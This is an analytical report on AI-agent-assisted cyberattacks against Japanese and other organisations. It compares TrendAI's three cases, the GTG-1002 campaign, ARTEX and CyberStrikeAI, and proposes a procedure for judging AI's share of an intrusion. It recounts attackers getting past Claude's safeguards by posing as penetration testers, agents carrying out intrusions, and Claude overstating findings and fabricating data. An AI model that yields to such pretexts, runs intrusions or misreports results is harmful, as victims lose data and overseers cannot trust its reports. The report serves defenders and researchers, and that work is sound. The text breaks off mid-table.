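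Agents need a lot of this capacity. At each step of the loop, the model usually has to read the task and all the earlier steps again. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for text, a task of 100 steps requires the model to read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100,000 tokens

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this costs about $10 for one target and $10,000 for a thousand. Compressing earlier results, as CyberStrikeAI does, lowers the cost, but each new target still adds to it. If an operator runs the agents on someone else's servers or account, the owner of those servers or that account pays.

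Stolen capacity can also help an operator get around providers' controls. Hayato Sasaki (2026) of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策*, describes a reported attack on Mexican government agencies. The attacker posed as a penetration tester to get past Claude's safeguards and turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused. An operator who hijacks a server running an open model faces no provider controls, while one who hijacks a commercial account still faces them but uses an account in the victim's name.

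Workflow platforms also attract attackers because they often store the keys to the software they connect. One break-in could give attackers access to a company's email and databases as well as its models.

At least one attacker has managed a takeover of this kind. Mimura (2026), in *AIエージェントを使ったサイバー攻撃、10時間未満にroot権限まで到達*, reports on an incident analyzed by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker used AI agents to gain root privileges, meaning full control of a system, on a company's network in under ten hours, and also hijacked the company's AI infrastructure. In Case B, only the operator's aim is known, and they may have gained no capacity.

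### Case C: ten months of attacks on edge devices

The operator in Case C ran at least six campaigns from January to October 2026 and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI's researchers described the operator as experienced, with "established practices for automation and evidence management".

The main targets were edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. Cisco sells many kinds of network equipment, Citrix sells gateways that let employees use their office applications from home, and F5's devices distribute incoming traffic among servers. Yamaha, the piano maker, also makes routers. It is separate from Yamaha Motor, whose contractor reported unauthorized access that autumn. Yamaha's routers are common in Japanese offices and rare elsewhere, so they are the clearest sign in the target list that the operator had prepared specifically for Japan.

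The operator had three ways into these devices:

- Published vulnerabilities are flaws that the maker or a researcher has already announced, usually with a fix. They work against owners who have not installed it.
- Management functions exist for administrators. An intruder who can reach them may be able to change settings or download the configuration without exploiting any flaw, much as the attacker in the FortiGate campaign did after guessing a password.
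- Configuration files can contain credentials, sometimes for other equipment as well, so one badly protected device can lead to the next.

Most of the suspected attack servers in the Japan-led investigation hosted AI tools for finding weaknesses and stealing configuration files, according to The Straits Times.

The operator also attacked servers running WebLogic, Oracle's software for large business applications. A company may put these servers on the internet so that customers or branch offices can use the applications. The Hacker News calls the attacks on exposed VPN devices and WebLogic servers opportunistic, meaning that the operator attacked whatever exposed systems it found. The WebLogic discovery lists fit that description, since they included organizations in the UK, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia, which have little in common as targets.

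A discovery list comes from reconnaissance, so it is weaker evidence of harm than even the validation activity in Case A. Such lists can still cause alarm. In a similar find in September 2026, the research group InfraHunter described six operations whose files an attacker had left in an open directory on a rented server in Singapore. The files included lists of web addresses belonging to the Japanese manufacturers Daikin and Nidec, but Mimura (2026) pointed out in *サイバー攻撃 者の公開ディレクトリから6つの作戦判明* that there was no confirmed breach or theft of credentials at either company. The same caution applies to the five countries in Case C. An experienced operator probably broke into something in ten months, but The Hacker News names no victim and no stolen data.

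### The three cases side by side

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period** | A short period in October 2026 | 24 days in August and September 2026 | January to October 2026, at least six campaigns |
| **Targets** | At least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan; also organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly among the 19 | AI workflow platforms, inference services and a GIS server | Edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha; WebLogic servers, including some in Europe, Qatar and Colombia |
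| **Way in** | Weaknesses that the platform looked for and tested; specific flaws not reported | Default credentials on the GIS server; other routes not reported | Published vulnerabilities, management functions and credentials in configuration files |
| **What AI did** | Ran a workflow from reconnaissance to reporting, with 44 agents | Sped up planning and tool development | Helped develop tools and scripts |
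| **What people did** | Set up the platform; further involvement not reported | Led the campaign | Ran the campaigns with their own established methods |
| **Known results** | Tests of suspected weaknesses and a report on each organization; no breach reported | Theft of land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data | No breach or theft reported |

The most automated case did not cause the most known damage. Timing may explain this, since Trend Micro published its findings within weeks of the tests in Case A. People who used a language model for planning may also have been more effective than the platform, but three cases are too few to tell.

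TrendAI's labels (AI-driven, AI-assisted and limited AI assistance) reflect how much of the attack AI carried out, which differs from how much AI helped the attacker. For example, Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) describes an attacker the company discovered in May. The attacker used about a dozen AI agents, working through a commercial coding assistant, to write and test malware that could evade security software from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents produced about 80 modules and more than 70 evasion techniques, and the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

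TrendAI might well class that work as assistance, because the agents made tools. But the agents cut weeks of repetitive manual work to days, and the tools were used in a damaging attack. The "limited" role of AI in Case C may therefore have helped the operator a great deal, or very little if an experienced person could have written the scripts in an afternoon.

### Old weaknesses and a larger workforce

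TrendAI concluded from the three cases that "AI has increased the attackers' workforce" and that attackers can now try thousands of entry points at once. It also concluded that the entry points, and the weaknesses that leave them open, are the same as before.

The cases support the second part well. The intruder in Case B used default credentials to enter the GIS server, and the operator in Case C relied on published flaws, management functions and stored passwords. The specific flaws in Case A are unknown, but Trend Micro says the attackers generally got in through outdated exposed systems and configuration mistakes. Separate research released around the Black Hat security conference in August similarly found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the familiar methods, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

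The operator in Case B sought AI platforms, a recent kind of entry point that few companies had a few years ago. The weaknesses may be familiar ones, such as a missing password, but a security team that checks only its websites and firewalls would overlook them.

A new weakness can also be of an old kind, since a flaw published last week is as much a "published vulnerability" as one from five years ago. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they discover. If flaws appear faster than companies can install fixes, the number of unpatched flaws grows even though their types stay the same.

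There is less evidence for a larger workforce. Only Case A involved a workforce of agents, and they are known to have run tests at 19 or more organizations, far fewer than thousands. The operator in Case C covered several continents using the kind of automation experienced attackers had before language models, although AI may have helped write some of it. TrendAI's "thousands at once" is better read as a description of what such platforms make possible than as a count of what these operators did.

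Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* (roughly "Only six minutes to compromise"), another TrendAI investigation, describes a stronger example. A Russian-speaking attacker working alone left more than 200 session logs from Gemini CLI, a Google tool for giving a model tasks by typed command. The logs covered about a month in March and April 2026. The model designed, wrote, installed and repaired the software for controlling a network of compromised machines. The attacker also used it to crack passwords, break into businesses that ran WordPress and plan telephone scams against older people in the United States and Canada. One person ran several criminal projects at once, which is close to having a larger workforce.

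### Whether scale makes old methods more dangerous

AI agents may change little for the easiest weaknesses, because ordinary scanners could find those long before 2026. Agents make more difference to the many neglected systems that have been safe only because nobody took the time to investigate an unclear response.

The kitchenware company's prize-draw site might be one of them. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance each month that an attacker would notice the site and recognize its weakness. The site would then have a 55 percent chance of going five years without this happening (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). If agents raised the monthly chance to 10 percent, it would have only a 28 percent chance of going one year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). These rates are invented, but after any such increase, five years without an attack would be little evidence that the site would be safe in the sixth.

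Cheap attempts also make smaller companies worth attacking. If an attack on a small shop has a 2 percent chance of yielding data worth $2,000, the attacker can expect $40 on average. Few skilled people would spend a working day on that, but it is profitable if the computing costs $10, as in the earlier example. Stolen inference capacity removes that cost and makes even less valuable targets worthwhile, so the two aims in Case B could have supported each other.

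Defenders don't automatically gain a comparable workforce when attackers do. Someone has to look at an alarm even if the attack that triggered it failed, and a security team that can handle an attack method once a month may be overwhelmed by it ten times a day. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes security staff facing a barrage of attacks, newly found vulnerabilities and false alarms. When many companies are attacked in the same week, they also compete for the same outside specialists.

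Speed adds to the problem. Trend Micro argued in May 2026 that defenders were losing the time that slower attacks had given them to strengthen their position, as work that had taken skilled attackers hours came to take minutes. In the Gemini CLI case, the attacker moved the whole command-and-control system to a new server in six minutes. The information needed to run it fitted into three text files totalling about five kilobytes. Trend Micro noted that taking down such servers still works but achieves less if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

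More attempts do not help, however, against a system without a usable weakness. If the kitchenware company has repaired a flaw properly, a thousand agents that try to exploit it will all fail. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign moved on after meeting well-maintained networks. Scale therefore raises the danger most for organizations that have left forgotten systems online and have relied, often unknowingly, on attackers being busy elsewhere.

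### What three exposed servers can represent

All three operators had left their servers exposed, so they may not be representative of other attackers. The obvious way they may differ is in being more careless, which does not necessarily make them less skilled. The operator in Case C was experienced and kept orderly evidence, but still left the server exposed.

The type of tool may matter as much. An agent platform can run a web interface that anyone may come across, and it stores reports and logs that make its purpose plain. An attacker who works by hand may leave less to find. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 attackers use agents, and that 10 percent of them leave their servers exposed, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Researchers could then find 20 attackers who use agents and 16 who do not. More than half of the exposed servers would involve agents, although only a fifth of the attackers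 used them. The bias could also run the other way if operators protect agent platforms better.

Chen and Matsukawa presented the three cases as illustrations of how AI's role varies. They do this well, because one good example is enough to show that a kind of attack exists. But one AI-driven case out of three does not mean that a third of attacks on Japan are AI-driven.

The sample is probably least representative of groups with suspected links to governments. Trend Micro's *2026年上半期のAPT動向を分析*, its review of such groups in the first half of 2026, describes attackers who exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix yet) and got in through their targets' software suppliers. They increasingly hid their command-and-control servers inside cloud services that companies already trust. Such groups seem less likely to leave a working directory publicly accessible, and some of their methods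 don't depend on the neglected entry points described in TrendAI's conclusion. That conclusion may hold for opportunistic attackers but understate what the most capable ones do.

Evidence gathered in other ways can show which findings depend on the sample. Sophos draws on a customer base of more than 625,000 organizations, so it can see even attackers who secured their own servers. Its sample is biased towards organizations that pay for security. Even so, Sophos also concluded that intruders still need a way in, still move through the network and still carry data out, but that the time this takes has changed.

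Attackers other than the operator in Case A also use agents. Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング*, roughly "Vibe hacking", describes two separate groups that attacked government bodies and financial institutions in Latin America. Both used AI agents from the first break-in to the removal of data. Trend Micro took the close similarity of their methods as a sign that the practice had spread widely among attackers.

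## How to judge how much of an intrusion AI carried out

TrendAI's labels condense many separate facts into two or three words. Other reports use percentages, such as the claim that AI carried out 90 percent of an attack. A reader can check either kind of summary by going through the evidence in a fixed order:

1. Establish what material the investigators had.
2. List the stages of the attack and mark those that demonstrably took place.
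3. For each stage, ask who chose what to do, who did it and who checked the result.
4. Grade the evidence behind each answer.
5. Only then choose a label, such as AI-driven, AI-assisted or limited AI assistance.

An assessment starts with the available material because that limits what anyone can conclude. An AI company can read what an attacker asked its own model, but it can't see what the attacker did with a competitor's model. Attackers already spread their work over several models and platforms. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expect that if this continues, no single observer will have enough data to detect such attacks reliably.

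To illustrate the third step, suppose an operator picks the kitchenware company from a list of retailers. An agent finds the forgotten prize-draw site, decides it is the weakest point and tests it. The platform prompts the operator for permission to break in, the operator clicks "approve", and another agent copies the members' database. The operator chose the target, and the agents chose the route and did nearly all the work. The operator's approval was the only check, but the log records only the click, and the operator may not have read the request.

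The fourth step needs only three grades. An action is "observed" if a record shows it happening, "inferred" if the traces are consistent with AI use but could have another cause, and "capability only" if the tool could have done it but nothing shows it did. The label should be based mainly on observed actions. If the answers differ from stage to stage, a single label for the whole attack will mislead.

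### What each kind of trace can show

Model logs are usually the best evidence because they record the operator's instructions and the model's replies in order. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave these logs on the attacker's machine. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes a large collection of them gathered by Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research group. The attackers had used AI to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for vulnerabilities. An attacker can therefore leave a long log of AI use without having let a model run any part of an attack.

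Logs can also show where a person stepped in. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from the espionage group that used ARTEX, in which the operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. No person could have read that much, but the figure overstates the amount of separate work because agents reprocess their earlier steps. Logs can also mislead, since the operator may have done other work outside the logged sessions and a model's output may describe a success that never happened.

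An agent's configuration sets out its role and the tools it may use. This shows what the operator prepared, but the agent may never have been used. Many settings are also defaults that come with the software, so an investigator learns more from the ones the operator changed.

A machine's command history can establish that a tool ran and against which target. But a person, a script and an agent can all issue the same command, though typing mistakes suggest a person. Without the output, the history does not show whether the command worked.

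Timing is often the only clue to AI's role in a victim's own logs. Kaspersky's CyberStrikeAI case, which Zorz also describes, shows the value and limits of timing as evidence. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing visible for two weeks. They then installed a program through which a model could send commands. It took two minutes to secure a way back in and examine the machine, and the model then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to move to other machines, copy credentials and export a database.

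A prepared script could have done the two-minute part just as fast. Choosing a route through an unfamiliar network within an hour is harder to script, so that speed is better evidence of an AI agent. Restarts of the control server happened mostly during business hours, which suggests that people were maintaining it.

Uniformly formatted reports show that someone used a fixed process, which could be as simple as a template. TrendAI relied on the uniform format in Case A, but it also found established evidence management in Case C, where AI had only a limited role. The format is persuasive in Case A mainly because the reports were on a server whose software could write them.

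The style of code and comments is evidence of who wrote a program. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, its study of the two Latin American campaigns, lists several signs of AI authorship in one backdoor:

- comments that explain the code to its user
- long notes on what each revision changed
- emoji in the program's messages
- unusually thorough error handling

These signs are weak evidence on their own. A careful programmer may write long comments, an attacker can delete them, and someone may have copied the code from an AI-written public project. An investigator also can't tell from them who later ran the program.

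### Mistakes that inflate the role of AI

AI can write a script used in an attack without running the attack, though people often confuse the two. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that used generative AI to improve a publicly available exploit so that it could scan large numbers of servers automatically. Once the group had the improved program, it could scan servers without consulting a model again. Earth Krahang also had an AI coding tool on its command-and-control server, but a programmer might naturally work there, so the tool's presence does not establish that it directed an attack.

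Investigators can also underestimate AI's role. In the Kaspersky case, the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only executed commands. The model ran on the attackers' server, so an investigator who examined only the victim's machine could have concluded that AI played no part.

Another error is to assume that a tool found on a server was used on a victim. In the FortiGate campaign, Team Cymru's evidence showed that CyberStrikeAI was on the attacker's server, but not what the tool did there. To link the tool to an attack on a victim, an investigator needs evidence such as an entry in the tool's log that matches a request in the victim's log at the same second.

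Finally, readers may mistake validation, or any other attempt, for a breach. Zorz reports that the ARTEX espionage group attacked more than 200 organizations in 11 days, but CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine, less than 5 percent of the targets. The true number may be higher, because CrowdStrike could confirm only the break-ins it could see.

### Why a percentage depends on what is counted

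In a hypothetical attack of 1,000 actions, software carries out 950 and a person carries out 50. The attack also involves six main decisions: which company to attack, which weakness to use, whether to break in, where to go next, which data to take and when to stop. The person makes five of these and an agent makes one.

- Share of actions automated: 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%
- Share of main decisions automated: 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%

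Both figures are correct. The 95 percent helps estimate how many attacks one person could run at once, but the 17 percent is a better guide to whether the attack could have gone ahead without that person.

Even the count of actions depends on what counts as one action. Suppose that 900 of the 950 automated actions were requests from an ordinary scanner, which an agent had started with one command. If we count commands instead of requests, the agent took 51 actions and the person took 50, so the automated share of the same attack falls from 95 percent to about 50 percent.

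Lawful programming shows a similar split between decisions and actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. If the same holds for attackers, a high share of automated work may indicate a skilled operator. Biasini found that attackers' skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI.

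### The 80 to 90 percent estimate for GTG-1002

The best-known figure of this kind is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, and Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* called it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but said that human operators had selected the targets.

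According to Sasaki, the operators picked the targets, and Claude then investigated several of them in parallel, mapped their systems, wrote attack code and tested whether weaknesses could be exploited. An operator gave approval before Claude collected credentials across a network. Claude then extracted and sorted the data, and documented each stage so that another operator could take over.

According to *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an Ars Technica article, Anthropic put the human role at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. This is compatible with the estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, since a handful of decisions can direct thousands of actions. Conventional software also handled some of the automation. Briefly's digest of the article quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude carried out specific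 technical tasks on the operators' instructions, while the surrounding software tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase.

Several outside researchers criticized Anthropic's report. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, traces of a known attack that defenders can search for, such as an address or file fingerprint. He also argued that attackers could already do the same things with existing tools, CyberScoop reported. Other researchers found that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

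Later evidence makes it hard to maintain the objection that AI agents cannot complete many-step tasks. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human intervention. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and Sasaki points out that the Mythos test included no active detection. Both models were newer than anything GTG-1002 could have used, so the tests don't establish what happened in 2025. The attacks that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky investigated in the autumn of 2026 are further evidence that agents can do such work.

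Beaumont's point about existing tools is partly right, because the group did rely on common ones, but who operated them was new. Sasaki argues that criminals had long automated the initial break-in, since a device model has the same flaw wherever it is installed. But each network is different inside, so moving through one had required experienced people. According to Anthropic, Claude did much of that work.

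The missing indicators are a more lasting problem because a later test of another model cannot replace them. Outsiders also cannot recalculate the 80 to 90 percent estimate without the underlying logs. The estimate is plausible as a share of actions, but they have to trust Anthropic's account of it.

The figure also measures effort, not success. Briefly quotes Anthropic's report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The operation succeeded in only a few cases, according to BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that fabrication is becoming less of a problem. They point to the software project curl, which now receives more reports of real flaws than before AI, although people still submit many AI-generated reports. But reporting a flaw to a cooperative project is an easier test than attacking a network whose owner resists.

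### Two campaigns in Latin America

The two attack campaigns that TrendAI studied in Latin America show how much the available material matters. It calls them SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064.

TrendAI had the conversations between the SHADOW-AETHER-040 attackers and their agent, which ran on Claude, because the attackers had left them on an exposed server. According to these conversations, the group compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026. The agent set up connections into the victims' networks, read configuration files, searched for passwords and copied databases. But the attackers supervised it and interrupted whenever it went off course. Trend Micro concluded that they used it "primarily as an assistant".

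SHADOW-AETHER-064, which TrendAI identified in April 2026, attacked financial organizations in Brazil. TrendAI had scripts from the attack but could not identify the AI model. Some scripts described their own reasoning and decisions, which a person has little reason to write into a throwaway program. TrendAI believed an agent had generated these scripts during the attack. These descriptions are better evidence than tidy comments or emoji because they concern the attack itself as well as the writing of the tools.

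The agents did similar tasks in the two campaigns, but the evidence supports different conclusions. In SHADOW-AETHER-040, the conversations show that the agent acted at most stages while people chose the direction and checked the work, so "AI-assisted" fits the campaign well even though AI was present from beginning to end. In SHADOW-AETHER-064, the scripts suggest that an agent acted, but they don't show how often a person intervened. People may have supervised it as closely as the agent in SHADOW-AETHER-040, or much less.

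Outside evidence also supports the account of the first campaign. A news report and then a fuller technical report described the same intrusions, and TrendAI matched the indicators of compromise in the technical report to its own findings. Even so, the conversations are weak evidence of how many victims there were. Sasaki, describing what appears to be the same campaign, notes that Mexico's electoral institute and the state government of Jalisco denied having been breached.

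Some of the attacks failed when the agents found no way further into networks with strong security settings. Trend Micro says AI agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations".

### The objection to "AI hacked the system"

*Stop saying AI hacked the system* (Caruana, 2026) discusses AI agents that got into a gym's booking system, Hugging Face and non-public information at Medicare in Australia. Caruana argues that the AI "found an unlocked side window and climbed in" rather than breaking down the door, and that headlines about AI draw attention away from the owners who left their systems unsecured.

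This criticism applies to Case B, where the intruder entered a server through its default credentials. A headline that blamed AI for the theft would obscure the default credentials, which the server's owner most needed to know about, and the person who led the campaign.

The argument is weaker for Caruana's own examples. Caruana writes that the AI found a previously undiscovered vulnerability each time, which the owner could hardly have repaired. Human hackers also depend on existing weaknesses, and we still say that they hacked their targets. The stage-by-stage questions are needed to establish who carried out an attack, because the weakness only explains how it was possible. A more accurate headline about Case B would be "Intruder who planned with AI steals land records through a default password".

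### Applying the procedure to Cases A, B and C

TrendAI had good source material in all three cases, but the published accounts give less detail and support some parts of the labels better than others.

In Case A, the reports on at least 19 organizations are observed results. Together with the 44 agents and the platform's known functions, they are strong evidence that software ran the validation and reporting. The platform must also have had some information about each target, either from its own reconnaissance or from the operator. For exploitation, command and control, persistence and exfiltration, the published evidence shows only that the platform was capable of them.

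The Hacker News does not report who chose the targets, how often the operator intervened or whether anyone checked the results. The operator probably chose at least the country, given the concentration on Japan. "AI-driven" is a well-supported description of the platform and its tests. Logs of agents choosing their next steps without instructions would support a stronger claim, while frequent corrections like those in SHADOW-AETHER-040 would suggest that AI assisted the operator.

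The "AI-assisted" label for Case B fits the published description, but The Hacker News doesn't specify which traces led TrendAI to this conclusion or how much time the model saved. It also doesn't connect the model to the theft of the land records. A person could have tried the default credentials without help, so AI may have contributed little to the most serious known result of the three cases.

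Case C has the weakest evidence because its label depends partly on what TrendAI did not find. Trend Micro found traces of AI in how the tools were made, which can show that AI helped write a script. But the lack of traces elsewhere doesn't rule out that the operator asked a model for advice on another computer, so "limited AI assistance" is best read as the minimum AI use that TrendAI could establish.

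### TrendAI's interests and the independent evidence

TrendAI sells defenses against the attacks it describes. On October 19, four days before TrendAI published the three cases, its parent company announced an initiative of up to ¥10 billion to strengthen the security of Japanese organizations "in the AI Era". Trend Micro (2026) said the initiative would support individuals and small and medium-sized companies, with additional access to TrendAI Vision One, TrendAI's security product. Public concern about AI attacks on Japan could therefore help the company win customers.

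TrendAI's commercial interest is a reason to look for confirmation, but it does not make the findings false. The company did little to exaggerate the threat, giving AI a secondary role in two of the three cases and maintaining that attackers still used familiar entry points. A company intent only on alarming its customers would probably have emphasized the 44 agents more. But security companies can also sell patching and monitoring, so even modest conclusions involve some commercial interest.

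The other investigators also have commercial interests. CrowdStrike, GMO and Kaspersky sell security services, and Anthropic sells the model that GTG-1002 misused. Anthropic's report could make the model look capable and the company look vigilant, although in it Anthropic also admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards.

Independent evidence supports the view that attackers used AI tools. Kaspersky confirmed that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI inside victims' networks, which shows that the tool can direct real intrusions after a break-in. GMO and CrowdStrike separately found ARTEX on attackers' servers. JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response coordination center, worked with overseas security companies on the Japan-led investigation that counted about 1,000 suspected servers. The Straits Times reported that the center had identified AI tools on the servers and was tracking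 600 to 700 of the servers.

None of this confirms the details of TrendAI's three cases. TrendAI's own analysis is the only source for the 44 agents, the tests of at least 19 organizations and the theft in Case B. The Hacker News and TECH+ summarize that analysis, so they do not independently confirm it. Likewise, the many articles about GMO's findings, such as eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026), do not independently confirm those findings.

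A tested organization could confirm that the tests took place by finding matching requests in its own logs. Another research group could do so with access to the server data, but it would also need the platform's records to confirm that agents had chosen and carried out the tests.

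## Who was behind the attacks and how widespread such servers are

The names of the people behind Cases A, B and C are not public. The Hacker News reported in late October that no evidence suggested the three cases share an operator, but this does not rule it out.

### One operator or several

The operators' methods are some evidence that they were different people. The operator in Case C had spent ten months attacking edge devices with established methods, while the operator in Case A relied on a platform that anyone could download. But attackers do change their tools. The operator in Case B was looking for cheap AI capacity in August and September, and Case A's platform, which would have needed a lot of it, was running in October. That sequence fits one person or two unconnected people equally well, since anyone who runs many agents needs capacity.

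The number of servers does not show how many operators there are. GMO concluded that the attackers it studied prepared a new machine for each campaign, so one operator can be behind several servers. Several people can also share a server.

Investigators link attacks through details that strangers are unlikely to share by chance, such as a login key, a private password or an unpublished script. In the South Korean bank case, CrowdStrike found that the attacker had typed a Telegram account name into a Claude Code session, according to 서 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 범인, 중국 거주 26세 추정…AI에 입력한 개인정보가 단서*. The same name appeared in a session about weaknesses in a Telegram-based gift marketplace and in traces of an attack on a Chinese payment platform. This is good evidence that the same person, or people sharing an account, worked on all three. The Hacker News reports no comparable link between Cases A, B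 and C.

### Why Chinese text is weak evidence

A heading in TECH+ refers to a Chinese-language feature common to the three attacks, but does not specify whether the Chinese was in the operators' own instructions or in software they had downloaded. This distinction is important for attribution.

Some of the web servers in the bank attacks carried a Chinese title meaning roughly "ARTEX autonomous penetration testing console", according to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026). The title appears to belong to the tool, so it would look the same whoever had installed it. Chinese text on Case A's server could likewise have come with CyberStrikeAI, whose developer is probably in China. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign also had CyberStrikeAI on a server, and Amazon judged that attacker to be a Russian speaker.

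Words that an operator typed are better evidence. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes a file on one of the attacker's servers that contains Chinese instructions for how the model should carry out penetration tests. But these instructions may have been someone else's template. Chinese corrections typed during an attack, in response to an unexpected result, would be stronger evidence that the operator speaks Chinese.

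Language models have weakened this kind of evidence further. An operator can give orders in one language and have a model write notes and code comments in another, for convenience or to mislead investigators. For example, the platform in Case A could produce Japanese forms, but nobody takes that as a sign that its operator was Japanese.

Even if investigators established that an operator spoke Chinese, that would not establish citizenship, because more than a billion people speak the language, including most people in Taiwan and many in Singapore and Malaysia. Citizenship would not establish state backing either, which requires evidence such as orders, payments or a long record of targets that serve a government's aims. TrendAI argued in a July 2026 report that shared tools were making attribution harder but that states' broader objectives remained visible, according to SecurityBrief US.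 Cases A, B and C offer little evidence of state backing, and the land records and email from Case B could interest either a spy or a fraudster.

A shared language is also weak evidence that the attacks had the same operator. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 70 percent of the attackers whose servers researchers find used tools with Chinese text. Three unrelated attackers would then all leave Chinese traces about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The true percentage may well be high while tools like ARTEX are popular.

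### The suspect in the South Korean bank attacks

Investigators know more about the person who may have attacked South Korea's banks. The attacker targeted at least nine banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers and exposed details such as their income and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Coker also reports that the attack affected about 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank.

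CrowdStrike suggested that the attacker was a 26-year-old in southern China, based mainly on a résumé that the attacker asked Claude Code to write. The attacker first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, but later gave the age as 26. CrowdStrike did not treat these details as proof of identity.

The Washington Post was less cautious. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026), it reported that investigators had pieced together the man's name, age and location, and it called the attacks "the work of an amateur". But the Post also described the résumé as fake, which makes it a doubtful source for his age and location.

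South Korean police are investigating, but as of October 8 they had not decided whether they were looking for one person or an organized group, according to Lee. They had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which the attacker had apparently used as cover. *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착* (Financial News, 2026) reports that they were also using CrowdStrike's analysis to try to identify the attacker. Lee mentions no arrest or charge, and the Post article that Slashdot quoted on November 1 still described the man as "allegedly" responsible.

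### How few people such an attack may need

If CrowdStrike is right, one person used a downloaded tool and a few language models to attack nine banks within a few weeks. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told the Post that "any pedestrian, non-hacker" could now use such frameworks. The case only partly supports his claim, because the attacker may not have been a beginner. The Telegram account name connects the attacker to at least two other hacking projects. The attacker also relied on other people's work, including ARTEX itself and the commercial services that disguised the connections.

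The attacker also used fairly easy entry points. According to Financial News, the attacker went after side services such as loan inquiries and left the banks' core systems alone. At least one service probably checked that users had logged in but not whether they were allowed to see the records they requested. S2W, a South Korean security company that analyzed the attacks, said that only an official investigation could establish whether AI had carried out the theft itself. One person may therefore be able to steal data from many banks through a simple flaw, but the case is not evidence that one person could take over a bank's core systems.

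GMO inferred that attackers were using the same methods against Japanese companies, but it named nobody. According to The Hacker News, TrendAI described Cases A, B and C as distinct from the published ARTEX attacks. The South Korean suspect is not a known suspect in any of these attacks.

### The count of about 1,000 servers

JPCERT/CC, the coordination center behind the Japan-led investigation, began work in early October. In mid-November, The Straits Times reported that the investigation had found around 1,000 servers that had been online since October and were suspected of serving as bases for AI-driven attacks. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them.

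Most of the servers hosted platforms such as ARTEX, and one contained traces of a programming tool from Anthropic. Some publicly accessible servers held software for examining how smartphone apps are built, and the investigators believe attackers used what they learned to try to break in through the interfaces behind those apps. If the kitchenware company had a shopping app, for example, the app would need such an interface to fetch a member's orders, and the company could easily test its website but forget to test the interface.

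One way to find servers like these is to start with an attack and look up the addresses in the victim's logs. S2W did this with information from South Korea's financial authorities and found that one attacking address had hosted an ARTEX control page and a program for connecting it to AI models. That server had been running since early September and apparently went offline after the press reports. Researchers find few servers this way, but each has a known connection to an attack.

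The other method is to start with the tool, as Team Cymru did when it searched for CyberStrikeAI's banner. Companies such as Censys scan the public internet and record how each address responds, so a search of their records for a control page's distinctive title returns every visible copy. This method finds far more servers, but a match shows only which software a server is running.

The published counts measure different things:

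| Investigator | Published | Servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S2W** | October 8 | Hundreds | Servers running ARTEX |
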